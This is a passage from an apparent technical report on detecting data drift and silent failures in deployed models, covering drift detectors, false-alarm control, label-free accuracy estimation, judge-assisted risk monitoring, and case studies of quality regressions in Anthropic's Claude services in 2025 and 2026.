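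Suppose the fraud detector has classified 10,000 payments with a 5% error rate. The standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, so DDM declares drift when p + s reaches about 5.65%. If the true error rate jumps to 10%, DDM detects the change after about 960 more payments. If the detector had already classified 100,000 payments at 5%, detection would take about 2,800 more, because the average error rate rises more slowly after a longer history. DDM would also miss the label shift in the earlier example, because the overall error rate hardly moved.

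Gama and colleagues reported large gains on artificial data and also tested DDM on Australian electricity prices. A decision tree trained on the period that DDM selected had an error rate of 10.4% on the final day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. But a day contains only 48 half-hour periods, so the first tree made five mistakes and the second made nine. Over the final week, the gap was smaller, with error rates of 19.9% and 23.5%.

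ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and repeatedly checks whether an older part of the window has a different average from the newer part. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the average is stable and shrinks after a change. The main advantage, according to *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007), is that the user does not have to guess in advance how fast the data will change. The method also has mathematical limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes.

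Used this way, both detectors need the correct label for every prediction, and they work best when labels arrive soon, which is rare for card fraud. ADWIN can also monitor a quantity that doesn't require labels, such as the average risk score, but then it only tests for a change in the data.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared 14 widely used drift detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then inserted one change at a random point and repeated this 50 times for each type of change. For each dataset, they tuned the detectors' settings on the other six. The table gives average F1 scores for sudden changes. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of changes detected), and a perfect score is 1.

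| Detector | What it watches | Columns reordered | One class relabelled | High values of a feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | Errors | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DDM | Errors | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

ABCD(X) detected reordered columns almost every time, but it could not detect relabelling because the inputs stayed the same. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that detectors without labels do better on changes to the inputs. This overstates how well ABCD(X) performed, since it also missed nearly every case where high values disappeared. It probably missed them because it checks how well a compressed model of the old data can reproduce new records, and the remaining records all resembled the old data.

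The error-based scores are low partly because each trial contained only one real change among thousands of records, so even a few false alarms greatly reduced precision. The model also kept learning from each new example, so it may have recovered before a detector reacted, whereas a frozen model would keep making the mistakes the change caused. In other respects the benchmark was easier than real life, since every label arrived immediately and shuffling had removed any seasonal patterns. Gradual changes were harder to detect accurately. DDM's recall rose to between 69% and 89% on these, but only 4% to 8% of its alarms were right.

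### False alarms

Suppose an operator tests 20 independent features every day at the 5% level, so that each test gives a false alarm on 5% of the days when nothing has changed. On such days, the operator gets one false alarm on average (20 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the features are correlated, the average stays the same but the false alarms tend to fall on the same days.

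The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature is then tested at the 0.25% level, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5% a day. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict when several features have changed, because it limits the expected share of detections that are false. On a day without drift, it offers no advantage over Bonferroni.

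Correcting for 20 features limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per day, but that still means false alarms on about 18 days a year. To get only about one a year from 7,300 daily feature tests, the operator would need a threshold of about 0.014% for each test, which would make small real changes much harder to detect. Tests that remain valid under continuous checking are a more principled solution.

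Singh measured false alarms over simulated 30-day periods by drawing each day's records from the reference data itself, so there was no drift to find. With the threshold at 0.2, the PSI depended dramatically on the number of records per day:

| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 |

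The KS test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size. Singh also says the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. Fourteen uncorrected tests at the 5% level should have produced false alarms on about half of the days, so the software had probably applied a correction already. If it had, the experiment doesn't measure how much the correction helps.

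Large samples cause the opposite problem, making trivial changes statistically significant. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank has 100,000 customers in each window, and the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15% and correctly rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, but the change is too small to matter in practice. With a million records per window, a gap of about 0.2 percentage points is enough for the test to reject. Du Pisanie and colleagues suspect this is why banks seldom use such tests.

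An operator with this much data should therefore set a threshold for the size of a change. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose dividing the change in each category's share by √(e(1 − e)) and averaging the results, weighted by e. They suggest that a value above 0.1 matters in practice. The change in the share of men scores 0.01, while the shift in payment amounts described at the start of this section scores 0.23. They also suggest measuring the overlap between the two distributions, which is easier to explain and is 80% for the payment amounts. The PSI with a fixed threshold is a crude rule of this kind, and it would rightly raise no alarm over the extra half a percent of men.

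Potgieter and colleagues' test accounts for both the size of a change and statistical uncertainty. The bank first sets how much change it can tolerate, for example 5 percentage points in the share of records in any risk category, and the test then checks whether the data show a larger change. The alarm threshold adjusts to the number of records and categories. If each category's default rate stays the same, the tolerance also limits how far the average default rate can move, to at most the tolerance multiplied by the sum of the categories' default rates. For categories with default rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 12%, a tolerance of 5 points limits the movement to 1 point (0.05 × 20%). This limit does not hold under concept drift, when the default rates themselves change.

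Too many false alarms lead to alert fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore the monitor or switch it off. Singh gives this as the reason to care about false alarms but did not study how engineers respond. The effect is plausible because false alarms can far outnumber real drift. If serious drift happens once every 90 days, the uncorrected tests on 20 features would produce false alarms on about 58 days for each real event, compared with four or five days with the Bonferroni correction. In the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, a method called GMA detected nearly every change, but 92% to 95% of its alarms were false.

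A simple way to reduce the burden of false alarms is to contact an engineer only after alarms on two consecutive days. If each day's false alarms are independent and occur 5% of the time, two in a row will start on about one day in 400, but real drift will be detected a day later. This works only if the windows do not overlap. An operator who compares the last 30 days with the reference every morning is testing almost the same data each time, so a false alarm on Monday will probably recur on Tuesday.

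## Detecting a fall in accuracy when the right answers are late or missing

Two-sample tests can show that this week's payments differ from last month's. But the operator of a fraud detector mainly wants to know, before the chargebacks arrive, whether the detector is making more mistakes.

### Drift scores as a warning sign

Drift also did little harm in two medical studies. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* follows a model that reads chest X-rays. When COVID-19 arrived, a drift detector raised an alarm after some delay, but the model's AUC hardly changed. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* compares the predictions of a hospital's blood-culture tool with real outcomes for a year from October 2021. Treatment protocols kept changing, and the patients included 328 cases of COVID-19, which was absent from the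 training data. The tool's AUC still averaged 0.78, in line with the 0.75 to 0.81 found in earlier validations.

Drift can even coincide with better results. On one of the loan datasets in *TabReD* (2024), errors fell as the data moved further from the training period, but on its insurance and housing data, errors rose with drift. *Time Matters* (2024), which tests biomedical language models across time periods, found that the correlation between drift and lost performance depended on how drift was measured, even for the same task.

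Some experiments do find a close link between drift and accuracy. In *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023), a classifier that recognised sentences about shopping got worse as the monthly data moved away from its development data. In *Combine and Conquer* (2024), a score that needs no labels had a correlation of 0.98 with a model's accuracy on photographs that the researchers corrupted more and more heavily. If all drift is of one kind and more of it always does more harm, almost any measure of change will also measure harm. Real drift is more varied, so a score that tracked accuracy last year may mislead when the data changes in a different way.

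Signals based on a language model's answers can fail as well. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked GPT-4o-mini through 30 long dialogues. Its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, while a measure of how stable its answers were rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as the replies became more alike. A monitor that alerts only when stability drops would have missed the failure.

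### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a fraud detector handles 100,000 payments in a week. Of these, 1,000 are small purchases at a new chain of shops, and the detector passes them all. The other 99,000 payments include 500 frauds, and the detector catches 450 of them.

Suppose a fraud detector flags none of 1,000 purchases at new shops. If honest shoppers made all of them, the detector catches 450 of 500 frauds overall, or 90%. If thieves testing stolen cards made all of them, it catches only 450 of 1,500, or 30%. The payments, risk scores and decisions are identical in both cases, so any formula that uses only these data gives the same estimate of the share of fraud caught, which must be wrong in at least one case.

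Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, for an arbitrary classifier, old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine accuracy on the new data only if they also determine P(Y|X), the chance of each answer for a given input. Knowing P(Y|X) is enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as building that classifier.

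Every label-free method has to assume something about how the data has changed. If the operator assumes covariate shift, P(Y|X) is fixed, and they can estimate accuracy by reweighting the old labelled payments to match the new mix of inputs. Under label shift, P(X|Y) is fixed instead, so the operator gives one weight to all the frauds and another to all the honest payments.

To see how far apart the two estimates can be, take 10,000 old payments. Of the 1,000 made at night, 100 were fraudulent, and of the 9,000 made by day, another 100 were. A crude detector flags every night-time payment. Later, the number of night-time payments rises to 2,000 out of 10,000:

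| | If this is covariate shift | If this is label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 289 | 2,650 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10% | 66% |
| Share of frauds caught | 69% | 50% |

The operator may know from other sources that a thirteenfold rise in fraud is implausible, but the unlabelled payments fit both columns equally well.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. It works if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Many neural networks are overconfident, and recalibrating them on old data often fails to fix this on new data.

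Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't require the model's confidence scores to be fully calibrated. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 labelled test cases right. The operator sets a confidence threshold that exactly 900 of the 1,000 cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 840 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 84%. This assumes that the share of cases above the threshold still matches the share of right answers. Constant overconfidence doesn't distort the estimate, because it raises the threshold along with the scores.

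The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of their experiments:

| New data | Average confidence, before recalibration | Average confidence, after recalibration | ATC, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images from other sources | 18.1 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
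| Familiar classes of object, unfamiliar types | 41.7 | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was very accurate except in the last row, where the model was tested on types of object missing from its training data. The error there was 18 points, which is far too large for an operator who wants to detect a five-point drop.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether labelled examples of past drift could make a fall in confidence a reliable estimate of the fall in accuracy. They fitted a line on images of familiar types and applied it to unfamiliar ones. On one dataset, this cut the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without a fitted line.

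New fraud causes the same sort of problem. If the thieves' small purchases look like ordinary shopping, the detector will pass them with high confidence and ATC will count them as right answers. Temperature scaling, the usual recalibration method, doesn't help with a two-class model because it leaves the ranking of the cases, and therefore ATC's estimate, unchanged. Newer estimators still depend on assumptions of this kind. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), for instance, assumes covariate shift.

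### Watching for disagreement

Another approach is to ask whether other models that fit the old data equally well would give the same answers on the new data. If they would not, the old data do not settle what the right answers are, and the deployed model may be guessing. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into a method called D3M. It has three steps:

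1. *Train.* The final layer of the network learns a probability distribution over possible class scores instead of a single set. The deployed model uses the average prediction.
2. *Calibrate.* The operator draws a batch of held-out inputs, samples many alternative sets of predictions from the distribution and records how often each set disagrees with the deployed model. Only the highest disagreement rate counts. Repeating this on many batches shows how high the rate normally gets.
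3. *Deploy.* The operator computes the same number for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it falls in, say, the top 10% of the calibration values.

Monitoring needs neither new labels nor the original training data, which helps a hospital that may not keep patient records on every device.

The mathematical guarantee covers an idealised version of the method with two classes, and it assumes that the right answer for each input never changes. With enough training data, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level as long as no alternative model disagrees more on the new data than on the old. If the highest disagreement rate among the alternatives rises, the method will detect this given enough new inputs. But if one alternative disagrees more while the highest rate stays the same or falls, the detection rate is little better than the false-alarm rate, however many inputs arrive.

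The guarantee also covers disagreement rather than accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which more disagreement implies more errors, but it cannot hold when the data have changed. It requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs (the largest change in the probability of any event), and disagreement can rise by at most that distance. An alarm therefore means that the model's performance has become uncertain.

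In the experiments, the team tested D3M on heart-disease records from different hospitals, a new collection of small photographs, and microscope slides of lymph nodes. The model had got worse in all three cases, so a perfect monitor would always raise an alarm. These are the detection rates with 50 new inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 10%:

| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Lymph nodes |
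|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 27% | 5% | 69% |

Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, did better on two of the three datasets, but it needs the original training data and has to retrain models during monitoring. The new photographs differed only subtly from the old ones, so the last two methods hardly ever detected a change, but both disagreement methods usually did. D3M's results varied widely on the heart-disease data, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. With only ten inputs, it detected 38% of failures there.

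The team also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no performance afterwards, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, did much worse as the share of patients from other age groups grew, and D3M and the methods it was compared with all detected the decline.

These results are encouraging for data that contains new kinds of patients or images. In fraud detection, however, it is a serious weakness to assume that the right answer for a given input stays the same. When thieves switch to kinds of purchases that used to be safe, every model that fits the old data will make the same mistake and label those purchases honest.

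### A bound that allows constant checking

If some true labels arrive, even late, the operator can measure errors directly. But checking the error rate every day increases the number of false alarms, just as repeating drift tests does.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) solves this with bounds that remain valid at every check. The operator first chooses a loss with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and decides how large an increase to tolerate. Suppose the model had a 5% error rate on 1,000 labelled test cases. In one of the paper's simulations, a sample of this size gave an upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured rate, which would put the bound here at 7.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm threshold is 12.5%. After each new label, the operator computes a lower bound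 on the average error rate since release and raises an alarm if it exceeds 12.5%.

A betting game shows how a bound can remain valid however often an operator checks it. In the game, a gambler starts with €1 and bets repeatedly, at fair odds, that the error rate is above 12.5%. If it isn't, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. An operator who raises an alarm when the gambler reaches €20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

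This protection makes the bounds looser. With 1,000 labels, a standard 95% bound for a single check lies 3.9 points below the measured error rate. A crude always-valid bound, which divides the 5% chance of being wrong among all future checks, lies 9.3 points below it. Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds are tighter than the crude version, so they detect problems sooner.

Their experiments show why it helps to measure the harm a change does and not just the change itself. They trained a network on handwritten digits, then blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or moved the digits. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance, though to a human eye it is probably the least harmful of these changes. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently did enough harm to matter.

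The main weakness of the basic method, which DDM shares, is that it averages over the whole period since release. Suppose a model makes 5% errors on its first 10,000 cases and 15% after that. The average reaches 10% only after another 10,000 cases. One remedy is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm as soon as any test does, but this leads to occasional false alarms over a long deployment. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method that detects larger harms sooner.

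The bound makes no assumption about the type of drift, but the labelled cases must represent the cases the operator cares about. Fraud investigators' labels, for example, do not represent the payments the detector let through. Labels can also mislead when the system's own decisions affect the outcome.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few true labels

Human labels are expensive, while a judge model (a language model that grades another model's work) can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, though with mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two:

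corrected error rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (true rate − judge's rate) on the outputs people checked

Suppose a judge finds errors in 8% of 10,000 patches from a coding assistant. People check a random 200 of those patches and find errors in 12%, while the judge found errors in 8% of the same 200. The judge's rate is 4 points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 patches is 8% + (12% − 8%) = 12%.

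In this example, the human checks alone also give 12%, but the judge makes the estimate more precise. If the 200 patches had happened to be unusually bad, with the judge finding errors in 10% and people in 14%, the corrected estimate would still be 12%, because the judge's results on all the patches would show that the sample was unrepresentative.

The benefit depends on how often the judge and the people agree. With 200 human checks alone, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. If the judge misses a third of the errors but never flags a good patch, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. Matching that without the judge would take about 530 human checks. A judge that flags patches at random would raise the standard error to about 3 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both of the judge's rates in the formula by a weight set from recent data. The weight is close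 to 1 for a good judge and 0 for a useless one.

They put these corrected estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's scheme. A poor judge slows detection, but the limit on false alarms holds however bad the judge is, as long as people label a random sample of current outputs and each weight depends only on earlier data.

In the tests, each time step brought one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones. The first test added increasing noise to photographs. A larger network served as the judge: it gave its own answer for each photograph, and the monitor counted mismatches as errors. The true average error crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 when using true labels alone. A method without labels never raised an alarm.

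The second test monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on questions that became harder at step 200. The average error crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with a judge and 530 without. Stronger judges led to earlier alarms. With adaptive weights, the average alarm came at step 509 with a slightly larger Qwen model as the judge and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

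The best judge reduced the delay after the crossing from about 250 steps to 170, roughly a third. This helps, but the judge is hardly a replacement for human labels. The team also accepted a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Many operators would find that too high, and a stricter limit would delay all the alarms. Today's judge models are much stronger than GPT-4.1, so the reduction may now be larger.

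### Testing the model under recreated conditions

When the data change and no new labels exist, an operator may also want to know what to fix. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* examines how well a model currently performs and how much performance would recover if engineers repaired a particular data fault.

The answer depends on why the data changed. Take a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls to zero for many users, they may have lost interest, or a broken database link may have lost their listening records. The model receives the same numbers in either case, but only the first group is likely to leave. The experiment below compares two standard estimators with simply assuming that nothing has changed. Reweighting assumes that the customers changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and reuses the old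 labels, which assumes that only the recording changed. The figures are average errors in the estimated F1 score:

| What really changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording of their behaviour | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator works well when its assumption is true and does worse than no estimator at all when it is false.

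The proposed method uses pipeline records, such as logs of failed database links, to separate the two causes. The operator recreates today's faults in old data with known labels. If 60% of current records lack the customer's age, the operator deletes the age from 60% of the old records and fills the gaps as the live system does. The operator then reweights the old records to match today's customers, using only the fields that the faults did not affect. The model's score on this altered dataset is the estimate of its current performance. Repeating the test without one of the faults shows how much fixing that fault would improve the score.

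The tests used real datasets with simulated faults. For missing data in the subscriber example, the combined method's estimate of the F1 score was off by an average of 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for reweighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the most accurate, but on loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

A simulated 12-week deployment, with five faults and labels that took 37 days to arrive, shows how the method could guide repairs. In week 6, the link to customer profiles failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a change in how the system recorded payment types would have helped most. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

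The method also missed the worst event of the deployment. In week 8, the share of users who left almost doubled and performance fell sharply, but the method's estimate of performance did not. The cause is unknown, though it was not the injected faults. The method assumes that users who look the same in the unaffected fields behave as they did before, so it can easily miss a change in their behaviour.

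### What a small budget of human labels buys

Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen outputs of a coding assistant every week. If the true error rate is 5%, each weekly estimate will usually be within 3 percentage points of it, and a four-week average will usually be within 1.5. This is enough to notice if the error rate doubles, whatever the cause, but the sample is too small to measure errors that occur once in a thousand outputs.

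Even a small sample can distinguish the two cases that look identical without labels. Suppose the bank picks 200 of its 100,000 payments at random each week and phones the cardholders. If the purchases at the new shops are honest, the detector misses 50 frauds a week, and the sample will contain two or more of them about once in 200 weeks. If the purchases are fraudulent, the detector misses 1,050, and the sample will contain at least two in 62% of weeks. A bank that raises an alarm whenever a week's sample contains at least two missed frauds would then discover the problem within four weeks about 98% of the time.

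The bank can do better by phoning more of the customers whose payments are new or unusual, as long as it gives those payments less weight when it estimates the overall error rate. It should still phone some customers at random, because new fraud may look ordinary.

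## Failures that leave no error in the log

The phone calls in the last example work because somebody checks the content of the answers, whereas most of the software around a model only checks whether an answer arrived.

An error log records the events that the software itself detects as faults. Most entries are exceptions (the program cannot carry out an instruction, such as opening a missing file), timeouts (a reply takes longer than a set limit) or failed requests (a server replies with an error code, such as 400 on the web). A programmer can easily write a rule that flags any reply slower than 30 seconds, but a rule that flags wrong replies would need the right answer to compare them with. If the coding assistant returns a patch in four seconds with code 200, the web's code for success, the software logs a success even if the patch deletes the wrong line.

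*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an alarm from Microsoft's cloud that goes off when a failure rate exceeds 4% over an hour. The attached record lists timeouts, failed calls and expired access keys. A monitor like this counts wrong answers as successes, so if a fault turned a hundred timeouts an hour into a hundred wrong answers, the measured failure rate would fall.

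A silent failure is a wrong or worse output that the software records as a success. Drift often causes silent failures, as when a fraud detector labels a new kind of fraud as legitimate with high confidence. Faults in a data pipeline, prompt, cache or compiler can also cause them, even when the world has not changed. Drift tests may then find nothing, and the operator has to work out what changed in the system.

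### When a wrong result looks valid

An agent can inherit a silent failure from a service it calls. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which programs request data) by sending each a query with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten ignored the filter, counted every record and returned the total with code 200, which signals success. In the worst case, the total was 691 times too high. When other faults are included, such as dropping a filter with a mistyped date, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently in at least one way.

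When an API ignores a filter, nothing in its response shows the error, but extra queries can reveal it. Suppose a catalogue holds 240 liver samples, 60 of them from women. The counts of liver samples from women and not from women should add up to 240. If the API ignores the sex filter, both queries return 240, and the sum is 480.

Dip and colleagues then planted faults in a test catalogue. Seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs, and three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 70.2%. Warning the open models that a result had failed the check only reduced wrong answers to 70.1%. When the surrounding software withheld the number instead, wrong answers fell to 1.7%, mostly because the agents said they could not determine the count.

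Passing tests can mislead in the same way. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 records of coding agents at work and confirms 170 silent failures, in which code passed its unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of a program) but had security flaws. The tasks came from security datasets, so the proportion in ordinary programming may be quite different.

### Three server faults, August and September 2025

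In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens (pieces of text) at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

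The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault involved the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic's models calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens as most likely, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. For example, if "4" has a 97% chance of following "2 + 2 =" and is dropped, the software picks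 from tokens that share the remaining 3%.

Engineers had added a workaround for this problem in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the fast, approximate method that found the most likely tokens. For some model configurations and batch sizes, that method returned completely wrong results. The failures depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

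Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The routing error was also too rare at first for a typical test to detect. If Claude normally passes 80% of an evaluation's 1,000 single-request tasks, and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and fail, the pass rate falls by only about 0.6 percentage points, while its standard error is about 1.3 points. In the worst hour the pass rate could have fallen by up to 13 points, but only an evaluation that ran during that hour and used the same routing as customers would have caught it. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

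Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers often could not examine the failures they needed to reproduce. The symptoms varied by platform. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the team did not immediately connect them with a routine change to routing made that day.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, the programmer Mike Hearn criticised an apparent absence of unit tests and Anthropic's plan to rely more heavily on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because a program can check which token has the highest probability without anyone judging the quality of an answer. Such a test would have caught the bug only if it covered the configurations that triggered it.

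Users helped make up for the gaps in testing. On 9 September, Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it identify and isolate the bugs, in its public incident record *Model output quality* (2025). By then the routing error had lasted about a month.

### Three product changes, March and April 2026

The next episode affected Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product around the model:

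| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Less text | Worse code |

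The first change made medium effort Claude's default. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box, and most kept the new default even after the company made the setting more visible. Anthropic later said the change was the wrong trade-off.

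The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has access to the reasons for its previous edits. The servers also keep a processed copy of recent conversations to speed up replies, but discard it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, because the servers would have to process the conversation again anyway. Instead, the software removed it on every later turn and left only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. Claude kept working, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its actions. The repeated removals also prevented the servers from reusing their saved copies, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their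 usage limits sooner than expected.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle. An internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

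The third change was a prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no decline in several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

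Together, these changes produced a confusing pattern of complaints. A programmer who had already chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Another with the same setting, who left a session idle over a long lunch, might have had worse results in the afternoon from 26 March onwards. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes affected people with the latest version. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first the reports looked like normal variation in user feedback.

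Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic initially implied in its public replies that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company later thanked the people who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples, and said they had ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems.

### What users' evidence could show

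The most detailed complaint, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), drew on one user's logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Claude wrote up the analysis for the user. Claude read 6.6 files per edit from 30 January to 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often.

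These numbers show a real change in how Claude worked for this user, but they do not establish the cause. The analysis attributed the change to a cut in Claude's reasoning, which seemed to coincide with an update that hid the reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that the update changed only the display and that the missing text had probably distorted the analysis. Cherny pointed instead to the lower default effort and to an earlier change, on 9 February, that let the model set its own reasoning length.

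The timing does not fully fit Anthropic's later explanation either. The number of files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 by mid-February, before any of the three changes. It had also dropped from 21.8 in the first week of the data to 6.3 in the second, so it varied a lot even when the user was satisfied. In March the user was running many more agents at once, on more projects, which could have changed the mix of tasks.

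Other evidence was weaker. One widely shared post claimed that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on a benchmark. VentureBeat reported that the first run used six tasks and the second used 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

Complaints can also lead to an investigation that finds no major fault. In autumn 2025, users reported that OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, was getting worse, although OpenAI saw no sign of this in its own use or its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation that found several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and Codex lost accuracy in long sessions that it had to summarise repeatedly. A bug also made it switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also adopted more complex setups, which may explain some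 of the decline.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

Company reports usually cover a few serious incidents. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one small system more closely. It is a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac, uses language models from eight providers and sends its owner messages through WhatsApp and Discord. Wu designed and operates it. The study covers every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, went on for some time while all automated indicators looked normal, and ended with a full written investigation. There were 22, which Wu sorted by mechanism:

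| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
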